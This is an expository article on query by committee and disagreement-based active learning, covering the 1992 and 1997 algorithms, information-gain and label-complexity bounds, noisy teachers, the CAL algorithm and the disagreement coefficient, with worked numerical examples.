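# Query by committee and disagreement-based active learning

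## Background: choosing which items an expert labels

Query by committee is a method for choosing which items an expert should label when there are far too many to label them all. Several models, called the committee, train on the same small set of labeled items and then predict labels for a large set of unlabeled ones. The expert labels the items on which the models' predictions differ. The method dates from 1992 and belongs to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the items to label. In passive learning, the items are drawn at random, and this is the baseline for any claimed saving in labels.

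Choosing which items to label matters because labels often cost much more than the items themselves. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds roughly 15 million labeled pictures. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) reports that labeling it took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. Recognizing a picture of a dog takes no special training, but labels that do require it cost more apiece. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that a trained linguist needs about ten minutes to mark the words in one minute of speech and nearly seven hours to mark the individual sounds. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires biologists with doctorates. Researchers call whatever supplies a label on request an oracle. It can be a person, a laboratory experiment or a long computation, and its labels can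 be wrong.

### One cut in 1,024 items

To see where the savings come from, suppose 1,024 items are sorted by some score, and a single cutoff separates the unacceptable items below it from the acceptable items at or above it. The top item is known to be acceptable, so the first acceptable item can be in any of 1,024 positions. Each position gives one rule for labeling the whole list, and these 1,024 rules make up the hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the learner may choose.

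The expert first labels item 512. If it is acceptable, the first acceptable item is between 1 and 512; if not, the first acceptable item is between 513 and 1,024. Either answer cuts the version space, the set of rules that fit every label so far, from 1,024 rules to 512. The expert next labels the middle item of the remaining half, and so on. Since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, ten labels leave one rule.

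Ten labels on random items do much worse. Only the highest item labeled unacceptable and the lowest item labeled acceptable help locate the cut, which lies somewhere in the gap between them. With n random labels the gap covers on average about 2/(n + 2) of the list, so ten labels leave about a sixth of it, or some 170 possible cuts. A learner that picked one of these at random would mislabel about 57 items on average. Halving the gap would take twelve more random labels, but only one label chosen by bisection. The expert would have to label more than 700 random items to have an even chance of locating the cut exactly.

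Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) give the general form of this comparison for a cut on a line in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. After n random labels, the error is on the order of 1/n, whereas each well-placed label halves the error. The label complexity is the number of labels needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. Here it grows with 1/ε for random labels, where ε is the tolerated error, but only with log(1/ε) for chosen ones.

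Most randomly chosen items fall outside the gap, where all the surviving rules already agree, so their labels are wasted. The items inside the gap, on which at least two surviving rules differ, form the disagreement region. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, call it the region of uncertainty and point out that the probability of a random item falling inside it is also the probability that the item's label is useful. That probability drops toward zero as learning continues. The region is easy to see in the sorted list, but for realistic models, mapping it exactly is slow or impossible. Using a committee as a substitute takes less computation, because the learner only needs a few rules that fit the labels so far and looks for items on which they differ.

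Bisection also assumes that one of the 1,024 rules is exactly right and that the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose the first acceptable item is number 300 and the expert wrongly marks item 512 unacceptable. This first label eliminates the true rule. All nine later labels are "acceptable", so the search identifies item 513 as the first acceptable one. The final rule mislabels 213 items, even though none of the expert's labels contradict each other.

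Theorists call a problem realizable when some rule in the class is always right, and agnostic when they make no such assumption. How many labels active learning can save depends heavily on this distinction. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarizes older results showing that active learning cannot, in general, do much better than passive learning in the fully agnostic case. However, Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the leading term of the label complexity, which dominates when high accuracy is required, is always smaller for the best active method than for passive learning. It is smaller by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule in the class, so the saving is large when that rule is nearly always right and becomes modest as its error rate rises.

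### Where the items come from

The sorted list always contains the most useful item to label. A collection of images or text may not contain such an item, and some early researchers had the algorithm build one. Eric Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) assumed that a human expert could label items built this way for most problems of interest.

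In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang again used bisection, this time in the space of inputs. They took one positive and one negative example and requested the label of the midpoint between them. The answer showed which half of the line between the examples contained the boundary, and they repeated the step on that half. With a computer program as the oracle, the method reached 99% accuracy on two artificial problems in an hour and a half, while standard neural-network training ran for 150 hours and fitted only 90% of its training data.

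Baum and Lang then tried the method on handwritten characters, with people labeling the images. The midpoint between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7 is a blend of the two. Many of the query images contained no recognizable character. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a "random-looking blur", to which people gave very inconsistent answers.

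The images had two separate problems. They were unlike anything a person would write, and they sat right on the boundary between two categories. Angluin and colleagues cite cognitive psychology research which found that people are typically inconsistent about the exact boundary of a concept. Switching to real items fixes only the first problem, because an algorithm that looks for informative items will still tend to pick borderline ones, which a human oracle labels least reliably.

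Constructed queries still make sense when labeling doesn't require a person to recognize the item. Settles describes a "robot scientist" from 2004 that designed and ran its own yeast experiments. Each label was whether a given mutant grew in a given mixture of chemicals. With active learning choosing the experiments, materials cost a hundredth as much as with random experiments, and a third as much as with always running the cheapest experiment.

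For human oracles, researchers moved to real items, chosen from either a stream or a pool. In the stream setting of Cohn and colleagues, items arrive one at a time, and the algorithm either requests a label or discards the item. This suits problems like speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful and labeling is laborious. Freund and colleagues analyze query by committee in this setting. In the pool setting, the algorithm starts with a fixed set of items. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, scored 319,463 newswire headlines with the current model and chose the four with the least certain predictions to label next. The scoring formula is called an acquisition rule. A stream requires only a yes or no decision for each item, while a pool lets the algorithm rank all the items before choosing which to label. Most applications now use a pool.

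### Uncertainty that a label can remove

Not every uncertain item is worth an expert's time. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare the question of whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty. They could settle the second question with a dictionary, but watching earlier coin tosses wouldn't help them predict the next one. Uncertainty that comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves, as with the coin, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, and that more information would remove, is called epistemic.

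A single model's output of 50% doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present, but a committee can help. If every member puts an item at 50%, they agree that it is a toss-up, and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If half the members give 95% and the other half give 5%, the average is still 50%, but at most one half can be right, and the item's label will be evidence against one of them. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, build their measures on this contrast. They argue that a learner should request labels where plausible models differ, since labeling an item whose outcome is like a coin toss leaves the learner about as uncertain as before.

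How much this is worth in practice is hard to measure, because on ordinary data nobody knows the true probabilities. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, got around this by building an artificial world. They trained generative models on real photographs, one for each class, and treated the images these models produced as the whole of reality. In that world one can calculate the true probability p of each class for any image, and a classifier's expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

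loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), averaged over all images

H(p), the entropy of the true probabilities, is the aleatoric part, which no classifier can reduce. KL(p‖q), the epistemic part, measures how far the classifier's probabilities q are from the true ones. Choosing images by KL(p‖q) reached the same intermediate performance with 47.8% fewer labels than choosing them by the entropy of the classifier's own predictions.

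That figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. The exact epistemic score is high whenever the classifier is wrong about the probabilities, including when it is confidently wrong. Committee disagreement is measured without p, by comparing the members only with one another. If all the members are confidently wrong in the same way, their disagreement is zero even though the exact score is high.

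Which of the two kinds of uncertainty applies to an item also depends on what has been measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Another label for an item in the overlap would teach the learner little, but the second measurement would show which class the item belongs to. When competent experts split evenly on an item, it may be better to find out more about the item than to get another opinion.

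### Labels for training and labels for checking

People request labels for two purposes, which studies often fail to distinguish. One is to train a better model. Here a label is useful if it improves predictions on other items, so the natural test is accuracy on fresh data. In a simple example from Settles, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. It was right 73.0% of the time after training on 30 randomly chosen labeled posts, and 81.0% of the time after training on 30 labeled posts chosen because it had been least certain about them.

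The other purpose is to get particular answers right, or to find out how often a model is wrong. Lewis and Gale drew a related distinction in 1994. It makes sense to show someone searching an archive the documents the model rates most likely to be relevant, while someone training a classifier learns more from labels on the documents the model is unsure about. The purpose also affects whether to label an item whose answer is close to a coin flip. Its label teaches a model almost nothing, but an expert may still need to judge it if somebody needs a decision on that particular item.

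Estimating the overall error rate requires expert labels on a random sample of the items on which models agree, including many that will turn out to be correct, as well as labels on the items on which they disagree. Suppose several models answer 1,000 questions and disagree on 100, and an expert reviews those 100 and corrects 40 answers. The review may be an excellent use of the expert's day, but it doesn't show how many of the other 900 answers are wrong. If 5% are, 45 errors remain, more than the expert found.

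For these reasons, a reported saving in labels means little unless the reader knows four things: what the acquisition rule selected, who or what supplied the labels, what the baseline was, and which errors the rule could never have selected. The baseline alone can change how large the saving looks. Lewis and Gale found that uncertainty-based selection cut the labels needed by as much as 500-fold, on categories that each covered fewer than one headline in 200. They note that when only one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no members. They gave the random baseline the same three positive examples that their own method started with, which makes the comparison much fairer.

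Errors on items that a rule never selects are the hardest of the four to see, because no label exposes them. Cohn and colleagues include an example in which the acceptable items occupy two separate areas and the first random sample happened to miss one entirely. A neural network trained on that sample predicted with confidence that the missed area contained nothing acceptable. The rule queried only where the network was uncertain, so it kept returning to the area already sampled and had requested no labels from the missed one after ten rounds of labeling.

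## The first algorithm: two random rules and a teacher, 1992 and 1997

The network in Cohn and colleagues' example never requested a label from the missed area because it was a single rule, and that rule was confident there. Many other rules fitted the same labels, and some of them marked items in the missed area as acceptable. Comparing two such rules could have exposed the gap. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, turned this comparison into an algorithm. With a committee of two, it works as follows:

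1. Take the next item from a random stream of unlabeled items.
2. Draw two rules at random from the version space and predict the item's label with each.
3. If the two predictions are the same, discard the item and return to step 1.
4. If they differ, request the label from the teacher, as the early papers call the oracle. Remove every rule that gives a different label from the version space, and return to step 1.

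The algorithm draws a new committee of two random rules for each item. Drawing at random requires a prior, which gives each rule a probability before anyone has labeled anything. The draws follow the prior, restricted to the rules still in the version space. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, studied a learner that predicts with one such random rule, and called it the Gibbs algorithm. If the right rule also comes from the prior, the Gibbs algorithm's expected error is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve.

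### What a query is worth

Every unlabeled item splits the version space in two. Let F be the share of the remaining rules, weighted by the prior, that label the item acceptable. The share that label it unacceptable is then 1 − F. The two draws differ if the first gives "acceptable" and the second "unacceptable", which has probability F(1 − F), or the other way around, which has the same probability. So

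chance of a query = 2F(1 − F)

An answer of "acceptable" shrinks the version space to a fraction F of its size, an information gain of −log₂ F bits. An answer of "unacceptable" gives −log₂(1 − F) bits. The first answer has probability F and the second 1 − F, so the expected information gain is

H(F) = −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂(1 − F)

Both quantities are largest at F = 1/2, where the chance of a query is 50% and the label is worth one bit. If the rules split 90 to 10, the chance of a query is 18% and the label is worth 0.47 bits. If they split 99 to 1, the figures are 2% and 0.08 bits. The algorithm favors evenly split items without calculating F, because two random rules differ on them more often.

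### The high-low game

Seung and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a game that is a continuous version of the sorted list. The teacher's cutoff is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each label shows whether an item lies above or below it. After a few labels, the cutoffs still possible form an interval of length V.

A random item lands inside this interval with probability V. Outside the interval, its label is already known, so the gain is zero. Inside, it cuts the interval at a random point, and the average gain is the average of H(F) over all values of F, which is half a nat. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. A random item therefore yields V/2 nats on average. When V has fallen to 0.01, the gain is 0.005 nats, and it keeps falling as the learner improves.

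The committee passes items in proportion to 2F(1 − F). Among the items that pass, F has the density 6F(1 − F), where the factor 6 makes the probabilities add up to one. With H measured in nats, the expected gain from a query is

∫₀¹ 6F(1 − F) H(F) dF = 7/12 nats, or about 0.84 bits

V does not appear in this formula, so the tenth query is as useful as the first. Each query typically multiplies the error by e^(−7/12), or about 0.56. Ten queries cut the error about 340-fold, while ten exact bisections would cut it 1,024-fold. Twelve committee queries reduce the error about as much as ten bisections, and they don't require finding the middle of the version space.

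The 1992 algorithm allows any even number of members and queries the items that divide them equally. Seung and colleagues derive a formula that gives 0.89 bits of information per query for four members and 0.92 for six, approaching one bit as the committee grows. But a larger committee divides equally on fewer items. Here a random item divides two members with probability V/3, and four members equally with probability V/5.

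Even with two members, the search gets longer as the algorithm learns. After ten queries V is typically about 1/340, so the algorithm must go through about 1,000 items to find the next one worth labeling. The time needed to find a query grows in inverse proportion to the error, which Seung and colleagues name as the practical drawback of their method.

Their second example is a perceptron, a rule that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and labels the item by the sign of the sum. The teacher is also a perceptron, so some setting of the weights labels every item correctly. With many weights, the version space has too complicated a shape to measure. Seung and colleagues estimated its size with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and needed a simplifying assumption to apply it to the committee. They compared the results with simulations. The error fell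 in inverse proportion to the number of labels per weight when items were chosen at random, and exponentially when a committee chose them. While there were few labels per weight, however, a committee of two did about as well as random selection.

The paper's two examples did not establish a general result. It ended with two questions: for which kinds of rules does the information gain per query stay above zero, and when it does, under what conditions does the error fall exponentially?

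### Two lists, two cutoffs

Seung took up these questions with Freund and two other new co-authors. They announced the main results in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, and Freund and colleagues published the full proofs in 1997. They first showed that high information gain does not by itself guarantee a low error.

Suppose there are two sorted lists, each with its own cutoff, and a random item is equally likely to come from either. The undecided intervals in the two lists have lengths V₁ and V₂, so the version space is a rectangle with those sides. Querying the middle item of the first interval halves the rectangle's area and yields one bit, the most any label can. The same is true of each later midpoint in that list, so a learner that always picks an item with the highest information gain may bisect the first list forever. The error depends on the rectangle's perimeter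 rather than its area, and V₂ never shrinks. A random rule is still wrong a third of the time on the second list, which supplies half of all items, so the overall error never falls below 1/6.

Filtering a random stream avoids this problem. After ten bisections of the first list, the undecided interval covers 1/1,024 of that list, while the second list is still entirely undecided. An item on which two random rules differ is then 1,024 times as likely to come from the second list as from the first, so nearly all the committee's next queries will come from the second list. More generally, the committee requests labels most often where a random rule is most often wrong. The information gain stays at 0.84 bits per query with any number of lists.

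The stream also lets the algorithm get around an older negative result. Eisenberg and Rivest had shown in 1990 that for many natural classes of rules, a learner that constructs its own queries cannot save many labels. The few items such a learner sees don't show which kinds of item are common, so it can't tell where a slight change in the rule would cause many errors. In query by committee, the unlabeled items supply this information without taking any of the expert's time.

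### When to stop

The theory assumes that the right rule was drawn from the prior. Given the labels so far, the right rule is then a random member of the version space, with the same distribution as each committee rule. So the probability that two committee rules differ on a random item equals the probability that one of them differs from the right rule, which is its expected error. In this model, the rate of disagreement measures the error without a separate labeled test set.

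Freund and colleagues use this equality to decide when to stop. The algorithm ends once it has discarded more than tₙ items in a row, where

tₙ = (1/ε) · ln( π²(n + 1)² / (3δ) )

Here n is the number of labels so far, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the required run of agreement is about 420 items at the start and about 1,340 after 100 labels. If the error were still above 1%, two random rules would differ on more than one item in 100, so such a long run would be very unlikely. The required run lengthens with n so that the chances of stopping too early add up to at most δ/2.

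That leaves the question of whether the algorithm ever stops. Their main theorem needs two numbers. One is the VC dimension d, the largest number of items that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For perceptrons it equals the number of weights. The other is g, a minimum for the expected information gain of every query, whatever the earlier queries and answers were. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the algorithm then stops with an error below ε, after inspecting fewer than m₀ items and requesting fewer than n₀ labels:

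m₀ = max( 4d/(eδ), (160(d + 1)/(gε)) · max(6, ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g)))² )

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) · ln(4m₀/δ)

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of items grows with 1/ε. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of that.

The proof bounds the number of queries by the information in their labels. With high probability, the labels of all m items in the stream would together contain less than (d + 1) log₂(em/d) bits of information, because later labels become easier to predict. The committee queries only some of these items, so the labels it receives can't contain more information than that. Each query adds at least g bits on average, so the number of queries can grow only logarithmically with m, and queries become rarer as the stream continues.

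If d = 10 and g = 0.67, a million items hold at most about 199 bits, enough for about 300 queries. The next nine million items allow only about 55 more. The gaps between queries therefore grow exponentially, and a long gap means that two random rules rarely differ. By the equality above, the error must then also be small.

### A minimum gain in any number of dimensions

The theorem is only useful where a minimum gain g exists. Freund and colleagues proved one for a class in which the version space is a convex body and each item cuts it with a plane. In many dimensions, random cuts are nearly worthless. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equator, so a typical random plane has nearly everything on one side. Two random points in the ball also tend to lie near the equator, however, and a plane that separates them has to pass between them. Requiring disagreement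 thus picks out the rare cuts that divide the volume well. The least favorable shape turns out to be two cones joined at their bases, and even there a query yields more than

1/9 + 7/(18 ln 2) ≈ 0.672 bits

for any number of dimensions.

The guarantee for perceptrons is much weaker. The proof requires all the remaining rules to lie within a cone, which the learner can arrange by first labeling random items without filtering. If the prior and the items are uniformly distributed in d dimensions, the guaranteed gain is then 0.672 · α^(5d) bits, where α is the cosine of the largest angle between a remaining rule and the cone's axis. In ten dimensions with α = 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, the guarantee drops to 0.0035 bits, and the bound on the number of labels rises to about 900,000. The 1992 announcement also argues that 0.672 bits applies to any rule that thresholds a smooth function,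 which includes many neural networks, but only once the version space is already small.

Some version spaces guarantee no minimum gain from a query. Freund and colleagues describe one made of two pieces far apart, the smaller of which holds only a tiny share of the probability. If nearly every random item separates the two pieces, most queries will only test whether the right rule is in the smaller one. The answer is almost always no, so the learner gains almost nothing. Freund and colleagues expected such cases to be rare, but did not know which conditions rule them out.

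### The bounds in numbers

The table applies the two bounds to d = 10, g = 0.67 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of labels needed with random items, leaving out an unknown constant factor.

| Tolerated error | Unlabeled items, at most | Committee labels, at most | Random labels, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83 million | 3,713 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 1.06 billion | 4,131 | 13,000 |
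| 0.0001 | 13.2 billion | 4,545 | 130,000 |

Cutting the tolerated error tenfold requires only about 400 more labels from the expert, while the computer has to inspect nearly 13 times as many items. This is worthwhile when items are free and labels are expensive, but impossible when a billion suitable items don't exist.

The last column is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2016) that this many random labels are enough when some rule in the class is always right, and that this number matches the known lower bounds, both up to constant factors. Freund and colleagues had only an older bound for passive learning, which gives 82,755 labels at an error of 1%, about 22 times the committee's 3,713. Compared with Hanneke's bound, the theorem guarantees no saving at 1%. It guarantees a saving only at lower errors, because the last column grows tenfold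 from row to row while the committee's labels barely increase.

These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm can do far better in practice. In *Query By Committee Made Real*, Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby ran a version of it on artificial problems with a known linear rule. In 45 dimensions, the error after k labels followed the curve 50 · 2^(−0.67k/d) percent, where d is the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions, the same formula predicts an error of 1% after about 84 labels, compared with the worst-case figure of 3,713. In 15 dimensions, the algorithm's error was about 0.7% after 120 labels, while a support vector machine, a standard method for learning such rules, had an error of about 6% after receiving labels for 120 randomly chosen examples.

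### Drawing rules from the version space

According to Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, nobody had implemented the 1992 algorithm as written, because every known way of drawing a random rule from the version space took unreasonably long. Their solution uses the fact that the committee needs the two rules only to predict the current item's label. They proved that, for linear rules and a uniform prior, the learner only has to consider the directions spanned by the labeled items and the current one. After k labels, it samples from a body of at most k + 1 dimensions, however many inputs each item has.

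To sample from that body, they use a random walk called hit-and-run. Each step draws a line through the current point in a random direction and moves to a random point on the part of the line inside the body. The theoretical guarantees require an enormous number of steps. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues took between a few hundred and a few thousand, so their committee is an approximation, though it worked well in their tests. Because the calculation uses only inner products between items, they could replace these with a kernel, a similarity function that lets a linear method learn curved boundaries. They named the result kernel query by committee.

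In an experiment, kernel query by committee had to sort photographs of faces, 5,100 pixels each, into men and women. Each of 20 random splits put 1,000 images in the training set and 456 in the test set. After 140 labels, the algorithm's average error was 3.6 percentage points below that of a support vector machine trained on randomly chosen images.

Better selection explains only part of this gap, because the two methods also learn differently from the same labels. When the researchers trained the support vector machine on the images the committee had selected, its error was between the other two. The labels came with the collection, so the experiment did not test whether people can label the selected images reliably. The last six images the committee selected were either badly overexposed or showed faces partly covered by scarves or sunglasses, and a person might well hesitate over these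 too.

### A prior that may be wrong

Real learners rarely know the true prior. Freund and colleagues showed that an approximate prior works if it gives every set of rules at least 1/λ of its true probability. The number of items to inspect then grows by a factor of about λ², while the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of λ. In the example above, a prior with λ = 10 requires as many items and labels as lowering the allowed error from 0.01 to 0.0001. The expert supplies about 830 more labels, and the computer searches about 13 billion items instead of 83 million.

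If the assumed prior gives no weight to the rules around the right one, no value of λ is large enough. Two random rules may then agree on item after item, and the algorithm stops with a wrong answer that both share. Disagreement also no longer equals error, because the committee could not have drawn the right rule. Later theory gives guarantees without a prior, but those guarantees still require the class to contain a good rule.

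### A teacher who makes mistakes

In the 1992 algorithm, a single wrong label permanently removes the right rule, just as it did in the bisection example. Kernel query by committee has the same weakness. In *Interactive Structure Learning with Structural Query-by-Committee*, Tosh and Dasgupta penalize rules instead of removing them. Each rule has a weight, which starts at its prior probability. When the teacher's answer contradicts a rule, the algorithm multiplies that rule's weight by e^(−β). If β is small, a rule can recover from a few wrong labels. Setting β to infinity gives the original algorithm.

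The right value of β depends on how reliable the teacher is. Tosh and Dasgupta assume that, for every question, the probability of the right answer exceeds that of any other answer by at least a margin λ (a different quantity from the λ for priors). Their proof holds when β is at most λ/2. If an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, the margin is 0.8 and β can be 0.4, so a contradicted rule keeps 67% of its weight. In the sorted list, the true rule would have lost a third of its weight after the wrong answer on item 512, and later labels could have raised that weight again.

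*Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018), a longer version, gives an extreme case. A teacher with eleven possible answers picks the right one 10% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. The condition still holds, but the margin is only 0.01. Each contradiction may reduce a rule's weight by at most 0.5%, so learning from this teacher takes a very long time.

Under these conditions, if the set of rules is finite and the right rule starts with some weight, its weight is certain to approach one in the long run. The right rule need not be drawn from the prior, which is more realistic. But without that assumption, the rate of disagreement no longer equals the expected error, so the 1997 stopping rule is no longer justified. The condition also does not cover a teacher with a systematic misconception. If the teacher's most likely answer to some question is wrong, more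 answers from the same teacher will only strengthen the wrong rule.

Structural query by committee also handles answers more complicated than a yes or no. Suppose an expert is helping to sort animals into groups. The algorithm shows a small sample of its current grouping, such as zebra, giraffe and dolphin in one group and whale and seal in another. The expert can approve it or correct a single fault, for example by saying that dolphin and whale belong together. To decide whether to show a sample, the algorithm compares two random groupings and asks the expert with a probability equal to the share of pairs in the sample on which they differ. Asking at every difference would waste the expert's time, because two random groupings of many animals nearly always differ in some detail. In *Diameter-based Interactive Structure Discovery*, Tosh and Hsu (2019) adapt an active learning algorithm from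 2017 for users who need only part of the answer, such as the best few items in a ranking, and show that the new algorithm can be made to tolerate noise.

### The search for the next query

Tosh and Dasgupta also shorten the wait between queries. Their "robust" variant draws many candidates and many pairs of rules, and queries the candidate on which the pairs differ most often, instead of testing items one by one until two rules differ. Most later committee methods also rank a pool by some disagreement score. Ranking saves much searching but loses some of the protection of random filtering. In the example of the two lists, the middle item of a tiny undecided interval scores exactly as high as the middle item of a wide one, so ranking may select the first even though labeling the second would prevent far more errors.

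Dasgupta and Tosh tested structural query by committee on linear rules with artificial noise, flipping each label with a fixed probability. A large β worked well when flips were rare and a smaller one when they were common, and the committee beat random selection at every noise level they tried. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the committee reached the same error with 1,250 labels as random selection did with 2,500. That test used the true labels, a favorable condition, but the committee still saved only half the labels, a much smaller gain than on the artificial linear problems.

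## Thresholds, intervals and linear separators: when disagreement provably saves labels

The 1997 guarantee depends on a prior, and a badly wrong prior can void it. The algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1994, which researchers call CAL after their initials, needs no prior. It takes items one at a time from a random stream and handles each as follows:

1. Look for a rule that fits every label so far and marks the new item acceptable, and for another that fits every label so far and marks it unacceptable.
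2. If both exist, the item is in the disagreement region. Request its label and remove every rule that gives a different one.
3. If only one exists, all surviving rules give the same answer. Record that answer as the item's label without asking the expert.

In a realizable problem, step 3 never records a wrong label, because the right rule always survives and any label the surviving rules agree on must match it. After m items the learner has m correct labels, only some of them from the expert, and as much information as a passive learner with m random labels. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, describes this as the very least one could expect of an active learning algorithm. CAL never requests a label it could derive, but it does not search for especially informative items.

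The saving can still be large. In the sorted list, the next item needs a label only if it falls in the undecided gap. After k items, the average chance of this is 2/(k + 2). These chances add up to about 13 label requests in the first 1,000 items and about 27 in the first million. Those 27 labels leave the same undecided gap as labeling all million randomly drawn items would.

CAL is more likely to request a label than a committee of two random rules. If 99% of the surviving rules give one answer and 1% give the other, the committee requests the label 2% of the time, while CAL always requests it. In the high-low game, a label requested by CAL therefore provides 0.72 bits of information on average, compared with 0.84 for one requested by the committee.

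### The disagreement coefficient

How many labels CAL needs depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks as the surviving rules close in on the right one. Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007. Define the distance between two rules as the probability that they label a random item differently. Let h* be the best rule in the class, B(h*, r) the set of rules within distance r of it, and DIS(B(h*, r)) the set of items on which at least two of those rules differ. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value, over all radii r above the tolerated error ε, of the ratio

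P( DIS(B(h*, r)) ) / r

Each rule in the set differs from h* on at most a fraction r of the items, but those items can vary from rule to rule. The ratio is the fraction of items on which at least one rule differs from h*, divided by r. Since that fraction cannot exceed 1, θ is at most 1/ε.

For cutoffs on a uniform list, the rules within distance r of the best cutoff z are those between z − r and z + r. They differ on items in that range, which has probability 2r, so θ = 2.

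Now suppose that the acceptable items form an interval in the middle of the list, covering a share w of it. If r is smaller than w, any interval within distance r has both ends within r of the corresponding true ends. The disputed items therefore lie in two strips of width 2r, and the ratio is at most 4. If r is larger than w, the set also includes every interval of width r − w or less, anywhere in the list, because such an interval mislabels at most w + (r − w) = r of the items. These intervals cover the whole list, so every item is disputed and the ratio is 1/r, which is largest when r is just above w. Hence θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w, and an interval covering 1% of the list has θ = 100.

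A linear separator through the origin labels an item by which side of a plane it falls on. Suppose the items are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. Tilting the plane by an angle φ changes the labels of a share φ/π of the items, so the rules within distance r of the best plane are the planes tilted from it by up to πr. The items they label differently form a band around the equator where the best plane cuts the sphere. When d is large, most of the sphere's surface lies near this equator, so even a thin band contains many items. For small r, the band's probability is about r√(2πd), which makes θ about 2.5√d, or about 25 in 100 dimensions. Hanneke gives exact lower and upper bounds on θ of (π/4)√d and π√d.

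### The guarantee without label noise

Hanneke proved that when the class contains a rule with zero error, CAL's error after n labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2 · exp( −n / (12θ · (d ln(22θ) + ln(3n/δ))) )

where d is the VC dimension. The error falls exponentially with the number of labels, at a rate set by θ and d.

The proof tracks how the disagreement region shrinks. Suppose the region currently has probability P. CAL requests labels for random items inside it, so passive learning theory applies there. After roughly θ·d labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, every surviving rule errs on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region's items. All surviving rules are right outside the region, so each is within distance P/(2θ) of the right rule. By the definition of θ, rules that close can disagree on at most θ · P/(2θ) = P/2 of all items. The region's probability therefore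 halves with roughly every θ·d labels, and about log₂(1/ε) halvings reduce both this probability and the error to ε.

The number of labels grows like θ · d · ln(1/ε) for disagreement-based active learning, while passive learning needs about d/ε. The table compares the two for an error of 0.1%, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Rules | d | θ | CAL labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
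| Cutoffs | 1 | 2 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Intervals covering 30% of items | 2 | 4 | 55 | 2,000 |
| Intervals covering 1% of items | 2 | 100 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Linear separators, 100 dimensions | 100 | 25 | 17,000 | 100,000 |

The full formula gives a much higher label count. For cutoffs, it guarantees an error of 1% with 95% confidence only after about 1,970 labels, though about ten are enough on average. The formula is useful for showing how the number of labels grows.

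Disagreement-based learning can save labels even when the disagreement coefficient θ is not constant. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses the term "logarithmic disagreement" for classes in which θ grows no faster than log(1/ε). The label bound then grows with the square of that logarithm, which is still far slower than 1/ε.

### Finding the first acceptable item

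With intervals, CAL saves no labels until it finds an item in the acceptable band. While every label so far is "unacceptable", a tiny interval around the next item fits the labels, and so does one that excludes it, so CAL has to request the label. If the band covers 1% of the list, finding the first acceptable item takes 100 labels on average, as in passive learning. After that, every interval that fits the labels contains this item, and each end of the band behaves like a cutoff. About 15 more labels locate both ends to within roughly 0.1% of the list. The total of 115 is far below the 1,400 in the table because the bound multiplies the labels needed for the search by those needed for refinement, whereas here they add.

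If the band covers only 0.1% of the list and the tolerated error is slightly less than that, the search alone takes about 1,000 labels. Passive learning needs on the order of 1,000 labels for the whole task, so active learning saves nothing.

A better selection rule cannot avoid this search. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider n evenly spaced items of which exactly one is acceptable. Each label of "unacceptable" eliminates only one possibility, so in the worst case any learner needs a number of labels proportional to n, even if it can construct new items to label. Any rare category causes the same difficulty if the learner starts with no example of it. A single known example, such as those Lewis and Gale supplied, would remove the need to search.

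Even straight lines in a plane can be this hard to learn. If the items lie on a convex curve, such as a circle, a line can separate any single item from the rest, so finding one acceptable item among n again takes a number of labels proportional to n. With lines, however, constructed queries help, because the learner can request labels for points off the curve. Wang and Dughmi show that the number of labels then falls to the order of log(1/ε).

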